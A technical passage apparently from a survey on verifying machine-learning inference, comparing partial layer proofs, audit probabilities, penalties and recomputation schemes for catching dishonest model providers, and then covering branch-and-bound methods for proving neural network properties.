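The best probabilities depend on how much harm the provider can do in each layer. Let $v_\ell$ be the harm from falsifying layer $\ell$ without detection. If the verifier checks the layer with probability $p_\ell$, the expected undetected harm is $v_\ell(1-p_\ell)$. A provider that knows these probabilities and can falsify one layer will pick the layer with the largest product. The verifier should therefore make the largest product as small as possible, which is called a minimax rule.

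To keep the expected harm at or below some level $t$ in every layer, the verifier needs $p_\ell \ge 1 - t/v_\ell$. A layer with $v_\ell \le t$ needs no check. The cheapest way to reach level $t$ is therefore

$$p_\ell = \max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{t}{v_\ell}\right).$$

The sum of these probabilities is the average number of checks. Lowering $t$ raises the sum, so the best $t$ within the budget is the one at which the sum equals $B$.

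Suppose five layers permit harms of 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, and the verifier can check two. If it checks only the first three layers with positive probability, the budget requires

$$3 - t\left(\tfrac18+\tfrac14+\tfrac12\right) = 2,$$

which gives $t = 8/7 \approx 1.14$. The probabilities are $6/7$, $5/7$ and $3/7$, or 0.857, 0.714 and 0.429. The last two layers permit a harm of only 1, which is below $t$, so leaving them unchecked is consistent with the rule.

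The verifier checks layers 1 and 2 together with probability $4/7$, layers 1 and 3 with probability $2/7$, and layers 2 and 3 with probability $1/7$. In a larger model, it can assign each layer an interval of length $p_1, p_2, \dots$, lay the intervals end to end, and pick a random starting point between 0 and 1. It then steps forward from that point in steps of length 1 and checks every layer whose interval it lands in, including the first. This always selects $B$ layers with the required probabilities.

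No other rule has a lower worst case. If the provider attacks the first three layers with probabilities $1/7$, $2/7$ and $4/7$, the expected harm in each before any check is $8/7$, for a total of $24/7$. Two checks can remove at most $16/7$, so at least $8/7$ remains whichever layers the verifier checks.

The table compares this rule with the alternatives, including NanoZK's score-weighted draw, which never picks the same layer twice. The scores are 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 throughout. The last column shows the result if these scores are wrong and every layer permits a harm of 8.

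| Rule for two checks | Chance of checking layers 1 to 5 | Worst expected harm if the scores are right | Worst expected harm if every layer permits 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two highest scores | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Uniform choice | 0.4 for each | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Draws weighted by score | 0.80, 0.57, 0.31, 0.16, 0.16 | 1.72 | 6.73 |
| Mixture with $g=0.5$ | 0.7, 0.7, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 2.4 | 6.4 |
| Minimax | 0.857, 0.714, 0.429, 0, 0 | 1.14 | 8 |

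The minimax rule is best if the scores correctly measure the possible harm, but it is as bad as a fixed set if they don't. If every layer permits the same harm $v$, the formula gives $p_\ell = B/L$, so uniform choice is optimal. Equal harm is the safer assumption when the provider can choose its changes freely, because a layer's response to small random noise doesn't limit what a deliberate change can do there. The scores are more useful if something else restricts the provider to small changes. A verifier that is unsure whether the scores are right can use the mixture, which does better than uniform choice if they are and better than the fixed set if they aren't.

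### The same problem in inspection and security games

Game theorists have studied similar choices by customs officers, arms inspectors and tax authorities for decades. *Audit Games* (2013) models a defender that can audit only one of $n$ targets. The defender announces the probability of auditing each target, and the adversary then attacks the target that benefits it most. A game in which one side commits first and the other responds is called a Stackelberg game. In the minimax example, where the provider gains exactly what the client loses, the verifier loses nothing by publishing its probabilities, as long as it keeps the draw secret until the provider has committed.

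Other models allow more than one inspection. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) has several inspectors, each able to audit only certain targets, which resembles the separate budgets in TensorCommitments. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes a model by Hohzaki in which an inspector divides a budget among several organisations, each with several facilities. An auditor responsible for several AI providers would have to divide its budget in the same way. Such models have also been used in practice. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) cites a 2008 paper by Pita and colleagues about a system deployed to protect Los Angeles International Airport.

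Results about several simultaneous attacks are harder to apply here. *Network Inspection for Detecting Strategic Attacks* (2017) proves that an equilibrium inspection strategy against one attack remains an equilibrium strategy against several, up to a certain number. *Inspection Game with Location-Specific Detection Capabilities* (2024) measures damage by the expected number of undetected attacks, summed over targets. But a client can reject the whole answer after finding one false layer. Two selection rules can therefore give each layer the same chance of being checked and still differ in how often they catch at least one of several false layers, as with the blocks of four.

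### When a penalty makes cheating unprofitable

Even a small detection probability can deter a provider if the penalty is large enough. Suppose the provider gains $G$ from cheating undetected, but loses this gain and pays a penalty $F$ if the verifier catches it. With detection probability $p$, cheating has a negative expected return when

$$(1-p)\,G < pF, \qquad\text{or}\qquad F > \frac{1-p}{p}\,G.$$

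At $p = 12.5\%$, the penalty must be more than seven times the gain.

A small penalty is enough to deter a provider that wants to save computation. Skipping one of 32 layers saves about $1/32$ of the computation, so if the verifier checks four random layers of every answer, the penalty need only exceed $7/32$, or 22%, of the cost of computing the answer. The same penalty deters the provider from skipping more layers, because the detection probability rises quickly with the number skipped. Without any penalty, the provider would do best to skip six layers, which would let it escape detection 41.6% of the time and keep an average saving of 2.5 layers of computation.

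If the verifier audits one answer in 100, a provider that replaces the entire model still goes undetected 99% of the time. To deter this, the penalty must be more than 99 times the cost of computing an answer. Solberg priced a 4,096-token inference at about an eighth of a cent, so the penalty would have to exceed only about 12 cents, which is probably less than the provider would lose if the customer left.

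Manipulating a single important answer is harder to deter. If the manipulation is worth $10,000 to the provider and the detection probability is 12.5%, the penalty must exceed $70,000 to deter it. A contract might not allow a penalty that large, and the provider might be unable to pay it.

A provider can also cheat safely once it knows the client has no audits left. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) builds on a classic model by Dresher, in which an inspector spreads a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of periods and the other side can count them. Suppose a client has one audit for two answers and chooses at random which to audit. The provider can behave honestly on the first answer and see whether the client audits it. Half the time the client does, and the provider can then cheat on the second without risk, however large the penalty. The client can avoid this by auditing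 each answer independently with probability one half. The average number of audits stays the same, but the provider never knows that an answer will go unaudited.

Heavy penalties also require checks that rarely fail honest providers. An honest provider's zero-knowledge proof passes unless there is a technical failure, but an honest floating-point computation might occasionally fall outside the tolerance in TensorCommitments. If this happened in one audit out of 1,000, a penalty of $70,000 would cost an honest provider $70 per audit on average. A wider tolerance would cause fewer false alarms but leave the provider more room to cheat.

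## Other ways to spend the same budget

Instead of checking a few layers for every answer, a client could spend the same budget on complete proofs of a few answers, or on much lighter checks that cover every layer. It could also focus the proofs on the parts of the model whose function matters most, or on the requests where a wrong answer would do the most damage.

### Full proofs of a random share of answers

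Suppose a client's budget covers a quarter of the work of proving every answer from a 32-layer model. The client can demand either a full proof of one answer in four, picked at random after the provider has replied, or a proof of 8 random layers for every answer. The table gives the chance of catching the provider when it tampers with a single answer.

| False layers | Full proof of a quarter of the answers | 8 layers of every answer |
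|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | 44.4% |
| 4 | 25% | 70.5% |
| 8 | 25% | 93.0% |
| 16 | 25% | 99.9% |
| 32 | 25% | 100% |

In this comparison, layer sampling is never worse than fully proving a fraction of the answers, and it is much better when the provider runs a different model. That substitution makes practically every layer relation false, so checking even one layer per answer would be enough to detect it. If the client instead bought one full proof for every 64 answers, any one substituted answer would go undetected 98% of the time.

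Stored replies are an exception, because a provider can save most of the computation by falsifying a single layer. It runs the first few layers on the new prompt, then continues with activations it stored from an earlier prompt of the same length. Each layer's output follows correctly from its input except at the layer where the two computations meet, so both methods catch this cheat only 25% of the time.

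Layer sampling also requires the provider to commit to every layer boundary of every reply. Full proofs avoid this extra work because the reply is already fixed when the verifier picks it, and the provider can rerun the model to produce the proof. If the commitments take 1 to 3% of the work of a full proof, as in zkComposer, and count against the client's 25% budget, the remaining 22 to 24% covers 7.0 to 7.7 layers instead of 8.

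That loss is small, but it doesn't shrink with the budget. A client that pays as much for proof as for the answer can afford about 2% of a full proof. The commitments would use up either half of that or more than all of it, so the client would do better to buy a full proof of one answer in 50.

Hashing is a much faster way to commit. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reports committing to 192 sets of Llama-2-7B activations, each covering 64 tokens, in 5.8 milliseconds. But a zero-knowledge proof of a selected layer would then have to include the hash calculation. At two bytes per activation, one set fills 8,192 blocks of 64 bytes. At Wang's rate of 25,000 constraints per block, hashing that set would add about 205 million constraints to the proof.

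For now, full proofs are easier to fit within the budget. Sable proves all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds, while NanoZK needed 50 seconds for one layer of width 128. The client also learns more from a full proof about the answer it covers. If 8 of 32 layers pass, the client can't rule out a change in one of the other 24.

### One path through every layer

A verifier can also check a tiny part of every layer. In the protocol from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider commits to all its activations with a hash tree and sends the root with the answer. The verifier replies with a random number that determines a path through the network.

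The path starts at one number in the output. The provider reveals that number, all the activations that feed into it, and the weights between them, and the verifier recalculates the number. The verifier then picks one of those activations at random and repeats the process for it, continuing until the path reaches the input. The verifier accepts the answer if every number along the path is right.

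The designers considered checking one random activation instead. They rejected this because differences between models usually appear in the late layers, so a check in an early layer would probably pass.

On Llama-2-7B, the verifier needs 12.4 milliseconds, compared with 2.36 seconds for zkLLM, and the provider avoids a proof that took 388 seconds on the same computer. The messages are larger, at about 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes. They also reveal weights and activations, so the method doesn't suit a model that must be kept secret.

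The guarantee covers a provider that runs a different model and commits to that model's real activations. A substitution that clearly changes the output can escape detection only if the two models' activations are similar or the path check misses a clear difference between them. Its chance of escaping is therefore at most $\varepsilon_{\text{sep}} + \varepsilon_{\text{tst}}$, where $\varepsilon_{\text{sep}}$ is the chance that two models give clearly different outputs but have similar activations, and $\varepsilon_{\text{tst}}$ is the largest chance that the path check misses activations that differ clearly.

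The designers estimated both probabilities by experiment rather than proving them, mainly by comparing the chat version of Llama-2-7B with the base version. The weights of the two versions differ by about 5% on average. The average difference in activations rose from 0.013 in the first of 32 layers to 0.267 in the last, and they found a measurable difference on every path they tested.

However, their measure compares the promised model's true activation with the result of applying its weights to the other model's activations. The verifier never sees the true activation and can only check whether the provider's numbers are consistent with each other. If a layer doubles its input and the true input is 5, a provider that claims an input of 4 and an output of 8 passes this check, although the measure gives a difference of $|10-8| = 2$. The experiments therefore show that the two models compute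 different things, but not how often the verifier would reject the substitute.

The same problem affects the designers' tests of forged activations. In about 3.5 million path evaluations on Llama-2-7B, no forgery came within 0.37 of the true activations. But a forger only needs numbers that are consistent along most paths, even if they don't match the true activations.

A single path has at most a $1/N$ chance of catching a provider that alters one activation in a layer of width $N$. Llama-2-7B has 4,096 activations per token between layers, so the chance is at most 0.024%. The verifier would need at least 1,180 paths to reach the 25% that a quarter-budget layer check achieves. At 3.4 megabytes each, these paths would take up about 4 gigabytes, more than a quarter of the model's size. The designers describe security against such a provider as an open problem for language models.

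### Recomputing sampled entries

TensorCommitments also has the verifier recalculate individual activations, but several in each selected layer instead of one in every layer. Baser and colleagues compared it with zkLLM and TOPLOC. In TOPLOC, a 2025 system, the provider sends a compact record of the largest activations in the last layer, and the verifier reruns the model to check whether it gets the same ones. The figures are for Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, which took 10.2 seconds to produce an answer on an A100 GPU.

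| | zkLLM | TOPLOC | TensorCommitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's extra time | 803 s | 0.141 s | 0.099 s |
| Verifier's time | 3.95 s | 0.081 s | 0.012 s |
| Verifier's GPU memory | none | 71.3 GB | none |
| Commitment per token | 5,500 bytes | 8 bytes | 2 bytes |
| Attacks detected | 100% | 82.6% | 96.0% |

TensorCommitments adds about 1% to the provider's inference time. It adds less on newer Qwen and Gemma models, where detection was between 94.9% and 96.3%. Almost half of the extra time goes into fitting a polynomial to the activations so that the provider can later open single entries.

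The network traffic is probably higher than the 880 bytes per answer that Baser and colleagues list. Those bytes cover the commitment and a proof that an entry belongs to it. They cannot also include the inputs needed to recalculate the entry, because one entry of a layer's output depends on at least the 5,120 activations that the same token had at the layer's input, which take up about 10 kilobytes at two bytes each.

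The detection rates also need careful interpretation because they come from TOPLOC's competitors, who designed some of their attacks to evade it. On the attacks from TOPLOC's evaluation, TOPLOC and TensorCommitments did about equally well. TOPLOC was weaker against providers that approximate the model. It caught 73% of low-rank substitutions and 62% of cases of 4-bit arithmetic, while TensorCommitments caught 92% and 90%. Both caught nearly all skipped layers.

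The 96% for TensorCommitments is also an average over simulated attacks, whereas zkLLM's 100% doesn't depend on the choice of attacks because zkLLM proves every operation.

TOPLOC and TensorCommitments both require a verifier with access to the weights, who could instead hire an independent company to rerun the model. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as inference, so a quarter of a proof takes as long as rerunning the model at least ten times. Cryptographic proofs are worth the extra computation mainly when the weights are secret or the client trusts nobody else to run the model.

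### How much difference to tolerate

A verifier that recalculates floating-point numbers can't require an exact match. Computers round after each addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions, which can change with the processor or the number of requests it handles at once. With three significant digits, $(1000+4)+4$ gives 1000 because each 4 is rounded away, while $1000+(4+4)$ gives 1010.

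The verifier therefore accepts any difference below a tolerance. Pal and colleagues' measurements suggest that coarse cheats such as 8-bit quantisation produce much larger differences than rounding in an honest computation does.

A deliberate attacker can use the tolerance itself. Suppose it adds an error just below the limit $\epsilon$ in each of 40 layers, always in the direction that does most harm, and each later layer enlarges the accumulated error by 10%. The error in the output is then

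$$\epsilon\,(1 + 1.1 + 1.1^2 + \dots + 1.1^{39}) \approx 443\,\epsilon,$$

although every layer passes. Real networks may enlarge errors more or less than this, so a tolerance that looks harmless in one layer needs testing across the whole model.

Widening the tolerance also makes forgery easier. In a test on a three-layer network that classifies irises, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reports that no forged set of activations stayed within a tolerance of 0.001 of the true values in all three layers. With a tolerance of 0.0046, about 2.5% did.

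The integer arithmetic of zero-knowledge systems removes the problem, because whole-number addition gives the same result in any order.

### Parts that a developer considers important

Sensitivity scores measure where a change moves the output most, but a developer may already know which part of a system makes the decision that matters. *DSperse* (Ivanov, Freiberg and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for proving such parts. The developer cuts the model into slices of one or more consecutive layers and picks which ones to prove. The paper's examples include the anomaly detector in a fraud-detection system and the emergency-braking module of a self-driving car.

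Each proof in DSperse shows that one slice turned its stated input into its stated output. DSperse has no cryptographic link between slices, so a provider could produce a valid proof for the braking module using invented sensor data. The framework leaves consistency between slices to audits, repeated computation or financial incentives.

Ivanov and colleagues measured the savings on LeNet-5, a small image classifier, using two proof systems and 70 pictures.

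| Part proved | EZKL | JSTprove |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 111.5 s | 5.6 s |
| Second convolution | 43.6 s | 2.5 s |
| First fully connected layer | 2.9 s | 0.1 s |
| Second fully connected layer | 2.7 s | 0.1 s |
| Output layer | 2.6 s | 0.5 s |
| All five slices | 163.2 s | 8.9 s |
| Whole model in one proof | 478.7 s | 9.8 s |

Slicing cut EZKL's total time by two thirds but JSTprove's by only 9%, so the benefit depends heavily on the proof system. Proving time also differs greatly between slices. The first convolution has less than 1% of the model's weights but takes 68% of EZKL's proving time, because the network applies the same few weights at many positions in the image. For a model like this, counting the budget in layers or weights would give a badly wrong estimate of proving time.

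The output layer takes less than 2% of EZKL's time, but proving only that layer would leave the provider free to change everything before it. If the developer's choice of slices to prove is public and fixed, a provider can limit its changes to the unproved slices as easily as it can work around a fixed set of high-scoring layers.

DSperse works much better if the client runs the parts of the model that the proof doesn't cover. For example, if a company adds a secret classifier to an openly published image network, the client can run the open network, send the result to the company, and receive a proof that the secret classifier processed exactly that result. The partial proof then gives the client full assurance, because no step remains unchecked. But fine-tuning often changes weights throughout a language model, leaving no large public part for the client to run.

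### The riskiest requests

A wrong answer in casual conversation may cost nothing, while one that triggers a payment could cost thousands of dollars. Virani (2026), in *AZR*, proposes a system that gives each request a risk score and chooses the check accordingly. It is for AI services whose results lead to transactions on a blockchain. The score is

$$R = 0.41\,V + 0.29\,A + 0.30\,D,$$

where $V$ is the money at stake, $A$ is how little the operator and its hardware have earned trust, and $D$ is how sensitive the data are. All three range from 0 to 1.

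When the score is below 0.30, the provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that signs a statement about the program it ran. The statement is unreliable if someone breaks the hardware's protection, which researchers have done several times.

From 0.30 to 0.70, the provider also commits to a record of its computation, and other parties have a week to dispute it. A disputing party reruns the model, and the two sides repeatedly halve the record until they find a single step on which they disagree. This takes about 40 rounds for a trillion steps. The blockchain then executes the disputed step. This works only if at least one honest party reruns the computation and objects in time.

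*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also proposes that a client apply the same halving method to two paid providers. If at least one is honest, the client can find the correct answer for roughly the price of a second inference.

Requests that score 0.70 or more also receive a zero-knowledge proof. With these weights, high monetary value alone is rarely enough to reach that score. A request with the maximum value and no sensitive data scores $0.41 + 0.29A$, which reaches 0.70 only if the operator has the worst possible trust rating. In AZR, a $100,000 trade based on public data would therefore normally not receive a proof.

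Most of Virani's performance figures are not measurements of a working system. The proving times for two smaller models come from earlier research, and those for LLaMA-7B are projections. Virani also assumes that 40% of requests are low risk, 40% medium and 20% high. The reported 80% of LLaMA-7B requests that finish within five seconds is the sum of the assumed low- and medium-risk shares.

Several figures also don't follow from the stated method:

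- Virani projects four hours to prove a LLaMA-7B answer, using a rule that time grows with the number of parameters to the power 1.4. Starting from the 210 seconds for the 110-million-parameter BERT-Base, this rule gives about 20 hours.
- The 48 minutes that Virani gives for a high-risk request to receive its proof are a fifth of those four hours. They are an average over all requests, four fifths of which have no proof, so a high-risk request would wait the full four hours.
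- The reported saving in blockchain fees is 61%. The formula gives 136,000 units per request compared with 265,000 for proving everything, which is a saving of 49%. Virani reaches the higher figure by dividing fixed costs over a batch of ten requests, but the formula adds a share of those costs to the 136,000 and can't reduce it.

The longer projections are out of date in any case, since zkLLM needs only minutes for a Llama model of the same size.

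A provider or client can also lower the score dishonestly. Splitting a $100,000 decision into ten requests of $10,000 each reduces $V$ from 1 to 0.1. Virani proposes deposits to discourage false statements of value, but acknowledges that splitting is harder to prevent.

Choosing requests to prove at random, with higher probabilities for those with more at stake, would avoid the sharp thresholds. The minimax rule for layers also applies to requests, and clients usually know more about the harm from a wrong answer than about the harm from a changed layer. Suppose one request in 100 has $100,000 at stake, the others have $100 each, and the budget covers one proof. If the client chooses uniformly and the provider falsifies the large request, the expected undetected loss is $99,000. The minimax rule selects that request 99.9% of the time and lowers the worst expected loss to about $100. The client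 must wait for the proof before acting on the answer, or it will only learn of the loss afterwards.

### Whether cheaper proofs make selection unnecessary

Multiplying a model's parameters by the number of tokens gives a rough measure of the work in a proof. By this measure, Sable in 2026 proves about 43 times as much per second as zkLLM did in 2024. Part of the gain comes from a newer GPU, and Sable's proofs, unlike zkLLM's, are not zero-knowledge.

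A full proof for 4,096 tokens takes a minute and a half and costs 6.4 cents, which is already affordable for any decision worth more than a few dollars but far too expensive for ordinary traffic. A client willing to pay 10% more for its answers could have only one in 410 to 500 fully proved. To prove every answer at that price, provers would have to become another 400 to 500 times faster relative to inference.

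As proofs require less computation, the case for proving only some layers is therefore weakening more than the case for proving only some requests. For open models, recomputing samples already adds only about 1% to inference and catches most substitutions. Layer proofs remain attractive when the model is secret and a client with a small budget wants some protection on every answer. Providing that protection would require a prover that is as fast as Sable and can also prove single layers, along with boundary commitments that take up much less than 1% of a full proof.

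## Partial effort in proofs about a network's behaviour

People who prove how a network behaves on a range of inputs, such as every slightly altered version of one picture, must also choose where to focus limited effort. They have the weights and don't depend on a provider's account of the computation.

Much of this work concerns networks with ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Across a set of inputs where no ReLU switches between active (positive) and inactive (zero), the network is a single linear formula, which is easy to check. But $N$ ReLUs allow up to $2^N$ combinations (*Learning to Split*, 2025), or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 ReLUs. Verification tools therefore begin with a rough calculation that covers all the inputs at once, then refine it in selected places.

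### Bounds for a small network

Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, use a small example with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

$$z_1 = x_1 - 7x_2 + 6, \qquad z_2 = 5x_1 - x_2 - 7,$$

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2).$$

The input $x_1$ ranges from −1 to 2 and $x_2$ from −2 to 1. Suppose someone wants to prove that the output $f$ never falls below −2.

The simplest form of bound propagation calculates an interval for each neuron, layer by layer. Here $z_1$ lies between −2 and 22, and $z_2$ between −13 and 5. After the ReLUs, the intervals are 0 to 22 and 0 to 5, so the output lies between $0-5=-5$ and 22. This interval contains every possible output, but it also includes numbers below −2, so the result is inconclusive.

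The true minimum is −1, at the input $(2, 1)$. The interval is too wide because it combines the lowest value of the first neuron with the highest value of the second, and no input produces both. When $z_2$ reaches 5, $z_1$ is 22.

CROWN, a more precise method, keeps track of how the neurons depend on the same inputs. It replaces each ReLU with straight lines above and below it. If the input $z$ of a ReLU lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, the neuron is unstable, meaning that it could be active or inactive, and

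$$z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l).$$

Using the lower line for the first neuron and the upper line for the second gives

$$f \;\ge\; z_1 - \tfrac{5}{18}(z_2+13) = \frac{78 - 7x_1 - 121x_2}{18}.$$

The right-hand side is lowest at $(2,1)$, where it is about −3.2. This is closer to the true minimum than −5 but still doesn't prove the property.

In deeper networks, the looseness builds up from layer to layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, measured this while dividing a tool's work between two graphics processors. To save memory and communication, they used plain intervals instead of CROWN for some intermediate neurons. This loosened the output bounds by up to 5.6 in a network with four layers of 256 neurons, and by up to 792 with six layers. The bounds were valid in every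 case.

### Splitting a neuron into two cases

When the bounds are inconclusive, a tool can split an unstable neuron into an active and an inactive case and calculate new bounds for each. It repeats this until it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time. The procedure is called branch and bound.

Splitting the second neuron is enough to settle the example. If $z_2 \le 0$, this neuron contributes nothing and the output can't be negative. If $z_2 \ge 0$, the output is at least $z_1 - z_2 = 13 - 4x_1 - 6x_2$, which is never below −1.

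Splitting the first neuron is less useful. In the case $z_1 \le 0$, the tool can also tighten the bound on the second neuron, since

$$z_2 = 5z_1 + 34x_2 - 37 \;\le\; 0 + 34 - 37 = -3.$$

The upper bound of $z_2$ falls from 5 to −3, so both neurons are inactive and the output is exactly 0. But when $z_1 \ge 0$, the lower bound on the output stays at about −3.2, and the tool also has to split the second neuron.

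| Method | Lower bound on the output |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −5 |
| Straight lines | −3.2 |
| Straight lines after splitting the first neuron | −3.2 |
| Straight lines after splitting the second neuron | −1 |
| True minimum | −1 |

Zhou and colleagues set out to prove a stronger property, that the output is never negative, but they work through only the case $z_1 \le 0$, where it holds. It fails in the other case, where the input $(2,1)$ gives an output of −1.

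### Scores for choosing neurons

A large network can have thousands of unstable neurons, and every split adds another case to examine. Tools therefore score the neurons by how much a split or a tighter bound is likely to improve the result. Zhou and colleagues use this score for an unstable neuron $k$:

$$\text{score}_k = \frac{(-l_k)\,u_k}{u_k-l_k}\cdot\max(0,\,-A_k).$$

The fraction is the largest gap between the ReLU and the upper line, which occurs at $z_k = 0$. $A_k$ is the average coefficient of the neuron's output in the linear lower bound. If $A_k$ is negative, the lower bound uses the upper line, so a larger gap makes the bound looser.

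In the example, the second neuron has a gap of $13 \times 5/18 \approx 3.6$ and a coefficient of −1, so its score is 3.6. The first has a gap of $2 \times 22/24 \approx 1.8$, but its coefficient is +1, so its score is 0. The tool would correctly choose the second neuron.

A neuron with a score of zero can still have inexact bounds, because its lower line can be loose. The tool can adjust the slope of that line without splitting the neuron, but the upper line is fixed once $l$ and $u$ are known. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) argues for concentrating splits where adjusting the slope can't help.

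The same paper argues against measuring sensitivity by the network's own gradient, which is how the Fisher score measures it for layers. An inactive neuron has a gradient of zero, even if its bounds are very loose. The second neuron is inactive at the centre of the example's input range, $(0.5, -0.5)$, so a gradient taken there would give it no importance, although it is the neuron worth splitting.

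The score is part of a longer formula from *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), known as BaBSR. A tool can compute it for all neurons in a single backward pass because it ignores most of a split's effects on earlier layers. The 2019 paper also found that scores can overstate the value of splitting neurons in the sparsest convolutional layer, which often improved the bound very little. BaBSR therefore leaves that layer until the estimated gains elsewhere are small. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) selects layers more directly, by taking the one with the highest total score and refining its highest-scoring neurons.

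### Testing the choice before making it

A tool can also use the score to shortlist neurons, then try splitting each one and compare the resulting bounds. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) introduced this method as Filtered Smart Branching (FSB). FSB takes the lower of the two bounds from each split and selects the neuron for which it is highest. In the example, this bound is −3.2 for the first neuron and −1 for the second, so FSB would choose the second.

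According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), a version of FSB is the default in α,β-CROWN, an open-source tool that has won the field's competition, VNN-COMP, every year since 2021. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether it is worth looking two splits ahead instead of one. They looked two ahead only for the first five rounds of splitting, when a bad choice affects the most later work, and then returned to FSB.

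On six image networks, α,β-CROWN with lookahead proved 413 properties that required splitting, compared with 411 without lookahead. Davis and colleagues report that lookahead made it 15 to 24% faster on average, depending on the network, but the average times in the same table give reductions of 8 to 22%. Three of the reported percentages match the times in a different row, so the lower range is safer to use.

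Lookahead made a larger difference in Marabou, another tool. On one set of 235 problems, Marabou solved 30 with BaBSR alone and 47 when Davis and colleagues used lookahead for the first five levels of splitting. With lookahead for the first four or six levels, it solved only 36. Nothing about the method explains why five levels should work so much better than four or six, so the gain from 30 to 36 may be more typical.

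### How many neurons to refine

After a split, a tool can tighten the bounds of other neurons, as when the upper bound of $z_2$ fell from 5 to −3. Tightening the bounds of every neuron takes time. Zhou and colleagues compared choosing neurons by score with choosing them at random. The table gives their averages per property for a network that classifies small photographs from the TinyImageNet collection.

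| Neurons refined per layer | Time, random choice | Time, chosen by score | Cases examined, random choice | Cases examined, chosen by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.3 s | 16.2 s | 485 | 388 |
| 20 | 18.1 s | 15.1 s | 381 | 342 |
| All | 22.4 s | 22.7 s | 278 | 278 |

Refining every neuron left the fewest cases to examine but took the longest. Refining the 20 highest-scoring neurons in each layer was fastest, taking a third less time than refining them all. With 10 neurons per layer, the score reduced the number of cases by 20% but saved almost no time.

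Zhou and colleagues report the same pattern for CIFAR-100, another set of small photographs. However, for all four selection rules they tested, every CIFAR-100 time is 1.61 to 1.63 times the TinyImageNet time, and every number of cases is 1.87 times as large. Separate measurements on different networks would be very unlikely to produce such constant ratios, so the CIFAR-100 figures add little support until someone repeats the experiment.

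The paper's main results are better evidence that tightening bounds helps. Out of 200 properties on CIFAR-100, the core method of α,β-CROWN proved 119 without the extra tightening and 126 with it. Adding a further technique raised this to 131. At most 168 of the properties could be true, so at most 37 more could be proved.

### Choosing layers for stored proofs

*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where a tool has to prove many similar properties, such as the effects of changing different pixels in one picture. The tool can store a template, which is a range of activations at some layer for which it has already proved that the output is correct. If the activations for a new property fall inside that range, the tool can skip the remaining layers.

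An early template saves more work when it applies, but it may apply less often. Suppose 40% of the properties match a template after layer 2 of a seven-layer network. This avoids $0.4 \times 5/7 = 29\%$ of the work. If creating and searching the templates adds 10%, the tool runs about 1.23 times as fast. If only 10% of the properties match, the templates save 7% of the work, which is less than the 10% they add, so the tool runs slower.

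Das and colleagues' system, FastCert, estimates the match rates from a small sample of properties and selects which layers, if any, should have templates. It was on average 1.13 times as fast as an earlier template-based method. If the sample is misleading, verification takes longer, but a property that matches no template still goes through the remaining layers.

### A loose bound and a missing bound

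In all these methods, neurons and layers that get no extra effort still have valid bounds. If a tool never refines the second neuron of the example, the upper bound of 5 on $z_2$ still holds. The resulting lower bound of −5 on the output is also valid, though too weak to prove the property. A bad choice of what to refine leads to more computation or an inconclusive answer, but the proof stays sound.

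In a partial proof of execution, nothing bounds the outputs of the unchecked layers. Suppose a provider runs the same network on the input $(2,1)$, and the verifier checks only the final subtraction. The provider can claim that the ReLUs produced 1 and 50, instead of 1 and 2, and return −49. The check passes because $1 - 50 = -49$. Leaving out the first layer therefore makes the proof unsound, since a false answer can pass.

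To get the same protection as in bound propagation, the verifier would need a valid limit on what each unchecked layer could have produced. The limits would also have to be tight. In Vorobyov and Ilyushin's six-layer network, using intervals for only some of the bounds loosened the result by 792, so simple limits would probably be of little use in a language model with dozens of layers.

A public selection rule is also less dangerous in a proof of behaviour than in a partial proof of execution, where a provider can use the rule to choose which layers to falsify. A developer could design a network whose important neurons get low scores, but this would only make the proof slower or inconclusive.

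*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scoring system that gives 10 points for a correct answer, 0 for an inconclusive one and −150 for a wrong one. A tool that guesses when its bounds are inconclusive would therefore have to be right more than 15 times out of 16 to gain points.

The penalty doesn't guarantee that the tools are sound. The organisers usually don't know the correct answers, so a tool that wrongly claims to have proved a property loses points only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues also point out that many methods assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round their results. A property that holds by a very small margin in theory may fail when the network runs.

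### Testing only some inputs or neurons

A proof that analyses only part of a network in detail is sound only if valid bounds cover everything else. Testing doesn't meet this condition because, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin note, a test checks a single input rather than the whole range of inputs.

Developers sometimes judge a set of tests by its neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates. Measuring coverage can reveal that the tests never used part of the network, but high coverage doesn't prove that the network is correct. In the example, the single input $(2,-2)$ activates both neurons, which gives 100% coverage. The output for this input is 17, so the test doesn't reveal that other inputs can produce a negative output.

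A stricter criterion could require a test for every combination of active and inactive neurons. Three tests are enough here, because the first neuron can't be inactive while the second is active:

| Input | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(2,-2)$ | 22 | 5 | 17 |
| $(0.5,-0.5)$ | 10 | −4 | 10 |
| $(-1,1)$ | −2 | −13 | 0 |

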